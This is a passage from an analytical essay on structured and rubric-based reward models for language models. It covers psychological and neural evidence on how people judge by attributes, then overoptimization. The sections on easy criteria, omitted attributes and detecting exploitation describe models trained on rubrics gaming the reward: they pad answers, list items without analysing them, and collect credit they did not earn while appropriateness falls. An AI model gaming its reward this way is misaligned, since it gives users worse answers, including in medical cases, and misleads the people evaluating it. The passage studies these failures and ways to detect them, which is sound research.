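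Different processes do produce different preferences when people simplify the comparison itself. Suppose an annotator ignores any accuracy gap of less than two points and then goes by clarity. She compares three answers that score 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy and 5, 6 and 7 for clarity. She prefers the second answer to the first and the third to the second, because the accuracy gaps are too small to count. But she prefers the first to the third, because that gap is two points. Her preferences go in a circle, so no model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce them. She judges in stages, but these differ from the stages that structured reward models copy, and her preferences violate the conditions behind the two-stage model.

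### The case that the stages are a folk theory

The staged account is popular partly because people describe their own judgments that way. When asked to explain a choice, most of us list the features we liked and say which mattered most. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that such explanations often come from shared theories about how people choose, designers who look for the stages in them may only be gathering evidence that people believe they judge in stages.

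Some of the support is weak because of how the studies were designed. The simulated kidney deciders followed rules taken from interviews, and the Reddit participants had to produce thoughts that they could label as costs or benefits. Similarly, annotators who must justify a verdict will produce something that looks like a justification. Self-report studies also suggest caution, because even people who seemed to know what drove their choices often used shortcuts instead of a full weighted sum.

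The system PrefPalette shows how designers can adopt the theory without testing it much. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as an implementation of "multi-attribute decision making", a process from cognitive science in which people split options into attributes and weigh them according to context. The paper cites Slovic's article on constructed preferences as one source for this process.

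PrefPalette predicts which of two Reddit comments will get more net votes. It uses nine attributes of style, such as humor and politeness, and ten of values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of one attribute, and a small model learns from these rewrites to recognize that attribute. The main model then learns how much each attribute matters in each community. Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted 84.9% of comparisons correctly, compared with 83.7% for a version without the attributes.

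That is a modest gain for a supposedly missing piece of human psychology. Net votes also combine many people's reactions, so there is no single judgment process for the model to match. The finished system doesn't use the stages either, because Li, Sclar and colleagues switch off the attribute models more and more often during training, until the main model works without them. The attributes may be a good way to train the model, but once trained, it scores comments directly, much as an ordinary reward model does. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check the learned attributes directly against human ratings.

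People may still judge in these stages. A folk theory can be right, and people clearly can judge attributes one at a time. But a reward model built on the stages could match people's verdicts, or their explanations, about as well even if people didn't judge that way.

### Evidence from brains and eye movements

Measurements taken while someone is deciding can avoid part of this problem. Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they evaluated foods. Activity related to how much people valued a food moved from the back of the head to the front in three periods, the first at 150 to 250 milliseconds and the last at 700 to 800. This pattern fits a value built up in steps from perception and memory, but because some value-related activity appeared within a quarter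 of a second, it also fits a fast overall impression followed by slower refinement.

In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Tusche and Hutcherson (2018) looked for individual attributes in brain scans. People chose foods either naturally or while focusing on health or taste. When they focused on health, healthy choices rose from 44% to 79%, and the fitted weight on taste fell by about three quarters. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, predicted each attribute whatever the instruction. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the side, prediction accuracy for most attributes depended on the instruction. Tusche and Hutcherson conclude that focusing on a goal changes how the brain represents particular attributes, not the combined value.

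The experiment is good evidence that the brain handles attributes separately enough to adjust them one by one. Whether the brain adds them up is less clear, because researchers can sometimes read information from a brain area even when the brain doesn't use it that way. The experiment is also a problem for designers who want to copy a fixed set of weights, because a one-line instruction changed the weights so much.

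Studies of brain damage suggest that people can value things both by their parts and as wholes. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews work on patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In one study, people learned the prices of invented objects. These patients chose correctly when an object's value was the sum of the values of its parts, but had trouble when it depended on the particular combination of parts. Vaidya and Fellows conclude that values are "cobbled together" more than calculated, or in some conditions inferred from the whole.

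Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, tracked the eyes of 39 healthy people as they chose between similar objects. People looked back and forth between the two objects about 1.9 times per choice and took 3.8 seconds when the parts had separate values, compared with 1.3 times and 3.2 seconds when only the combination had a value. The researchers had taught them which kind of value to use, so the experiment shows that eye movements can distinguish the two methods, but not which one people use by default. People could easily use both methods when judging AI answers. For example, they may count each wrong figure in a heat-pump explanation separately, but whether a joke in a condolence note is kind or cruel depends on everything around it.

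Even when people judge by parts, they may not add up each option's parts before comparing the options. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, trained two monkeys to choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them. A weighted sum of the two attributes described the monkeys' choices well. The researchers recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area long thought to compute overall value. At any moment, about 10% of the neurons responded to both attributes of the chosen drink, as a signal of overall value should, while 20 to 30% responded to just one.

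When a monkey looked at an attribute, neurons responded more to its value and less to the value of the same attribute in the other drink. The neurons were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. A researcher who saw only the choices could easily have concluded that the monkeys first worked out a total for each drink. This clearly illustrates Hoffman's point, though the neurons came from one brain area, and other areas may compare totals.

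People may compare separate attributes and whole options at the same time. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* describes a theory in which attributes compete with one another in some brain areas, whole options compete in others, and both kinds of competition influence the choice. Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, tested this kind of model on 40 men. One choice was between a 90% chance of €20 and a 30% chance of €60, which are both worth €18 on average. The researchers varied the difference in average value separately from which number stood out as the largest. The standout number affected the men's choices, response times and mouse movements, which it shouldn't have done if they compared only average values. Overall, a model that compared both the separate attributes and the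 average values fitted best, although people with different attitudes to risk seemed to use different strategies.

This evidence is stronger for separate attributes than for a fixed sequence of rating, adding and comparing. It also comes from studies of how people judge snacks, bets and invented objects, which they can take in at a glance. An annotator needs minutes to read two long answers, and nobody has shown that people judge them by the same processes.

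If the results do carry over, they raise a problem for most structured reward models. ArmoRM, for example, scores each answer separately, so it can't compare the two answers on accuracy before combining attributes. This doesn't matter if people judge by a weighted sum of the differences, which is the same whether they compare or combine first, but it does if they ignore small differences or pay more attention to whichever attribute differs most.

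### Tests that could separate the accounts

Defenders of imitation need to show that a staged model predicts choices better than one with the same information and flexibility but no stages. Beating a plain weighted sum isn't enough, as the generic additive model showed on the simulated kidney choices. Critics need either a model of whole answers that predicts new choices just as well, or evidence that verdicts usually come first and shape the attribute ratings. Examples of people rationalizing are not sufficient. The coherence shifts in choices between jobs are evidence that verdicts shape ratings, but the ratings seem to shape the verdicts too.

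Predicting choices that involve trade-offs absent from the training data would be a harder test for a model than the usual one. Cousins and colleagues held out choices at random, so the test cases resembled the training cases. They could instead hold out every pair in which one patient has more dependents and the other would gain more years of life. A model that has learned how a person treats each feature should still predict those choices, but one that has only learned which combinations tend to win may not.

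A second test changes attributes separately and then together. Suppose annotators prefer an explanation to a clumsier version 73% of the time, a gap of 1, and to a version with a factual error 88% of the time, a gap of 2. If the attributes add up, the gap for a version with both faults should be 3, and annotators should prefer the original 95% of the time. If the figure stays near 88%, clumsiness has little or no effect once the explanation contains an error. This would directly test the fourth of Cousins and colleagues' conditions. PrefPalette's rewriting method could produce the versions, though researchers would need to check that each rewrite changed only the intended attributes.

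Process traces could then show when annotators form their verdict. Eye tracking would show whether they move between matching passages in the two answers or read each answer as a whole. Researchers could also interrupt some annotators early and ask for a verdict. If the early verdict nearly always stays the same and later attribute ratings agree with it, the staged account has the order wrong. If verdicts change as annotators check each attribute, the staged account is more plausible.

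As a separate control for training on reasons, developers could train one reward model on reasons from the annotators who made each choice, and another on equally accurate reasons from people who had only been told which answer won. If both models improve equally, the benefit comes from the information the reasons give about the answers. If the first model improves more, that would suggest the annotators' reasons also contain information about how they judged.

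### A false account of people can still give control

A designer who mainly wants control doesn't need most of this evidence. As long as the attribute scores determine the model's reward, she can change a weight or correct a score and predict how the reward will change, even if every annotator judges on instinct.

By this standard, some models that imitate people more closely offer less control. PrefPalette has no separate attribute scores to adjust after training. A reward model that writes human-like reasons might not base its verdict on them, and the signal that Wang, Liu and colleagues used rewards good reasons and a correct verdict without requiring the verdict to depend on the reasons. A developer could test for this dependence by deleting or reversing one of the written reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes.

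Control over a reward model's settings becomes a problem when designers mistake those settings for facts about people. A weight of 0.6 on accuracy may be a good policy even if no annotator has ever weighed accuracy that way, but the designer then has to defend it as a policy, not as a description of how people judge. If a hospital told patients that its kidney allocation model "decides as you would," it would be claiming that the model reaches decisions the way they do, which accurate predictions of people's decisions can't support.

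Cousins and colleagues accept that their conditions describe an ideal. People sometimes contradict themselves or let the order of the options sway them, which the model rules out. They ask whether such a model matches the process people use or an idealized version of it. For normative fidelity, the idealized version could be the better target, since few people would defend choosing who gets a kidney by which patient appeared on the left. The conditions are also simple enough to explain in a sentence or two, so researchers could ask people whether they want a decision to meet them.

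## Do these findings hold once a model is trained against the reward?

Psychologists have mostly tried to predict judgments of things that nobody designed to score well. Einhorn's choice of formula did not change the biopsy slides, and a model that favored parents did not change which patients in the kidney comparisons had dependents. Training against a reward model does change what is being scored, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. After a few hundred rounds, the reward model is scoring answers that differ from the ones developers tested it on in whatever ways raise the score.

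Goodhart's law describes the risk: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with single-score reward models, using a second "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger AI systems did better overall, but the gap between the score they were trained to raise and the gold score was about as wide as it was for smaller systems.

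### When attributes trade off

Equal weights often do well because attributes tend to be positively correlated, but training can change that. Early on, a system may learn to make its answers both more accurate and clearer. Once it has made the easy improvements, adding detail starts to make answers less concise. Selecting answers by their total score has a similar effect, because if two answers have the same total, the more accurate one must score lower on another attribute. With three statistically interchangeable attributes, the correlation between any two is −0.5 among answers with the same equally weighted total, whatever it was across all answers.

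Suppose that after training, accuracy, clarity and brevity have pairwise correlations of −0.4. By the earlier correlation formula for weighted sums, scores with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 then correlate at only 0.56 with equally weighted scores. The table also shows the effect of a smaller error in the weights. Its percentages are the share of random pairs that the two sets of weights rank differently.

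| Correlation between attributes | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 against equal weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 against 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 (9%) | 0.99 (3%) |
| −0.4 | 0.56 (31%) | 0.97 (7%) |

The training method can also magnify small errors. Many rubric studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the system writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a system writes eight answers about heat pumps, four like A and four like B. With a weight of 0.55 on accuracy, A scores 6.98 and B scores 6.90, which GRPO converts to 1 and −1. With a weight of 0.53, A scores 6.89 and B scores 6.94, which GRPO converts to −1 and 1. A difference of 0.02 in one weight therefore reverses the direction of training, and the converted rewards are as large as if the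 scores had differed by three points. In practice, noise in the attribute scores would weaken this effect.

A criterion with a large weight can also stop affecting training. If every answer in the group meets it, it adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group's average reward removes that amount. The remaining criteria then determine what the system learns, even if their stated weights are small.

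In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards that combine several reward models. They found that the correlation between these components significantly affects when further training starts to do harm. To prevent this, they adjust each component's weight during training, so that training stops raising a component's score once a higher score no longer means a better answer.

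### Easy criteria and missed decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of a weighted sum in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which are the kind it trained on. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

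Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. It also made the answers about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% and the other in 94% of the pairs where it had a clear preference.

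The researchers' explanation is that a weighted sum can reward a reminder to drink water as much as the right decision about urgent care, although the reminder is far easier to produce. They checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the roughly 1-point change from a paraphrase.

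They then changed one thing at a time. All the trained models in the table are averages over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
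| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. The new weights didn't help either, though they tripled the importance of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. A penalty for departing from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Training the model to imitate good answers from the same source, without a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data alone can't explain the fall in appropriateness.

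ProRubric, the researchers' remedy, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is a group, $W_k$ is the total weight of its criteria, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the system meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 20%. If the criteria are met independently, a small improvement on the hard one raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on an easy one. Under a weighted sum, both improvements would raise it equally.

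A language model also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. These conditions penalize some faults not mentioned in the original criteria. Without them, appropriateness was 34.5.

The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and a judge that read the original criteria and gave one holistic score did about as well as ProRubric. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately.

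A reward rule can also be too strict for a model to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tried a bonus for passing every criterion and similarly suggests that such successes were too rare to guide the model.

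ProRubric only slowed the damage. The model trained with it still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can earn extra credit. With a larger model, ProRubric scored 45.8 and the weighted sum scored 29.5.

The weighted sum's effect also varied by subject. It lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria, scoring them holistically and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which groups and rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

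### What the rubric leaves out

A score that omits an attribute can still track it if the attribute usually goes with something the score includes. Training can break that link. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a medical model's answers before and after it was trained using a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

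The judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to whether an answer contained something, and only 8.6% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something unwanted. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what it should mention.

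This explanation attributes the problem to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Both can be right. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria can't explain that part of the loss, since grouping added none, but they could explain the two thirds that remained.

Adding the missing attribute to the reward can make the model perform worse. When *Learning to Learn from Context* penalized long reasoning, the model's score on a test of using new information fell from 24.6 to 20.9, below its score before reinforcement learning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) encountered the same growth in length, but limited only the length of the final research plan and let the model reason at any length beforehand.

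### Structured rewards against single scores

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reducing complex goals to one number makes the reward easy to exploit, and that several separate signals leave fewer loopholes. Controlled tests only partly support this view.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tested a reward model with two kinds of output on one shared language model. One output learned an overall score from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The others learned from people's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, using squared error. Training minimized the sum of the two losses.

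The researchers then used the reward model on prompts from a different collection. In one test, they trained a small chatbot with reinforcement learning. In the other, the chatbot wrote up to 405 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best, which also favors answers that score well because of flaws in the scoring. The researchers measured the quality of the results with a larger reward model trained on the new collection.

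Training a single-score model and an attribute model jointly gave the best results in both tests, reinforcement learning and picking answers. Averaging the scores of separately trained models raised quality steadily during reinforcement learning, but the average picked worse answers than the single-score model alone because the attribute model was weak. Another method, which scored length separately from quality, did not prevent reward exploitation during reinforcement learning.

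The jointly trained model did about as well when the researchers used only its overall score, without the attribute scores. The attribute ratings seem to have helped by training the shared model to capture more information about each answer, so the final reward didn't have to be a sum of attribute scores. The advantage also depended on the underlying language model. When the researchers used a larger one, the ordinary single-score reward model showed no clear exploitation on the unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave better results.

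In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with Bradley–Terry models more directly. They trained the same model on medical questions with different rewards, then measured how often each version's answers beat those of a stronger model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, learned from the model's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Single score, learned from its own and stronger answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
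| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on varied, excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The plain rubric did no better than a single score. To refine it, a language model repeatedly compared the two highest-scoring answers and added criteria that distinguished them. For one question about a dangerous blood clot, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of the two answers met. The rubrics and the single-score models used different language models for scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

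Zhang and colleagues focus on excellent answers because, in their analysis, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Here $r$ is the answer's reward, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 55 times larger for an answer with a reward of 0.9 than for one with a reward of 0.5. Errors in ranking the best answers therefore do far more damage than errors in ranking poor ones, and average accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can hide these more harmful errors.

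*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that training with checklists beat training with existing reward models on most benchmarks. But on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, training with a single-score reward model won by a large margin. These benchmarks measure how good the trained system is, which isn't quite the same as how much it exploits the reward.

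When a model is trained against a rubric, its score from a separate judge can rise and then fall, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found with single-score rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In the science domain, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

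Their remedy ignores a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. Ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no remedy, scoring 27.0% in medicine. But the peak score in medicine was almost the same whether or not criteria were ignored, so a developer who knew when to stop training could have got nearly the same result without the remedy.

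### Using separate scores to detect exploitation

If the reward rises while quality falls, a developer using a single-score model can tell that something is wrong but not what. Separate criteria let her check the credit given for each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the criteria for which a model had just begun to earn credit and had three stronger judges check whether it was deserved. When a weak judge supplied the reward, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit when an answer met only some parts of a requirement, which a developer can fix by splitting the requirement.

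Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depended on the content it was supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. A developer can't run this test on an overall score alone, because that score isn't linked to a particular passage. Fan and Yoon's own method scores whether an answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports it, and keeps the lowest of the three scores.

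Written criteria also allow a check on training that doesn't need a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much the probability the model assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank as the model learned to follow the rubric unprompted. When a weak judge supplied the reward, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The training reward kept rising, so it gave no sign of that peak.

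These checks cannot reveal a fault in an attribute that nobody scores. In the medical studies, the harm showed up only on measures outside the reward. A developer could therefore leave brevity out of the heat-pump reward but keep measuring it, and stop training if the answers start to grow too long. If she later adds brevity to the reward, the system will learn to satisfy that measure too, and she will need to track another measure outside the reward.
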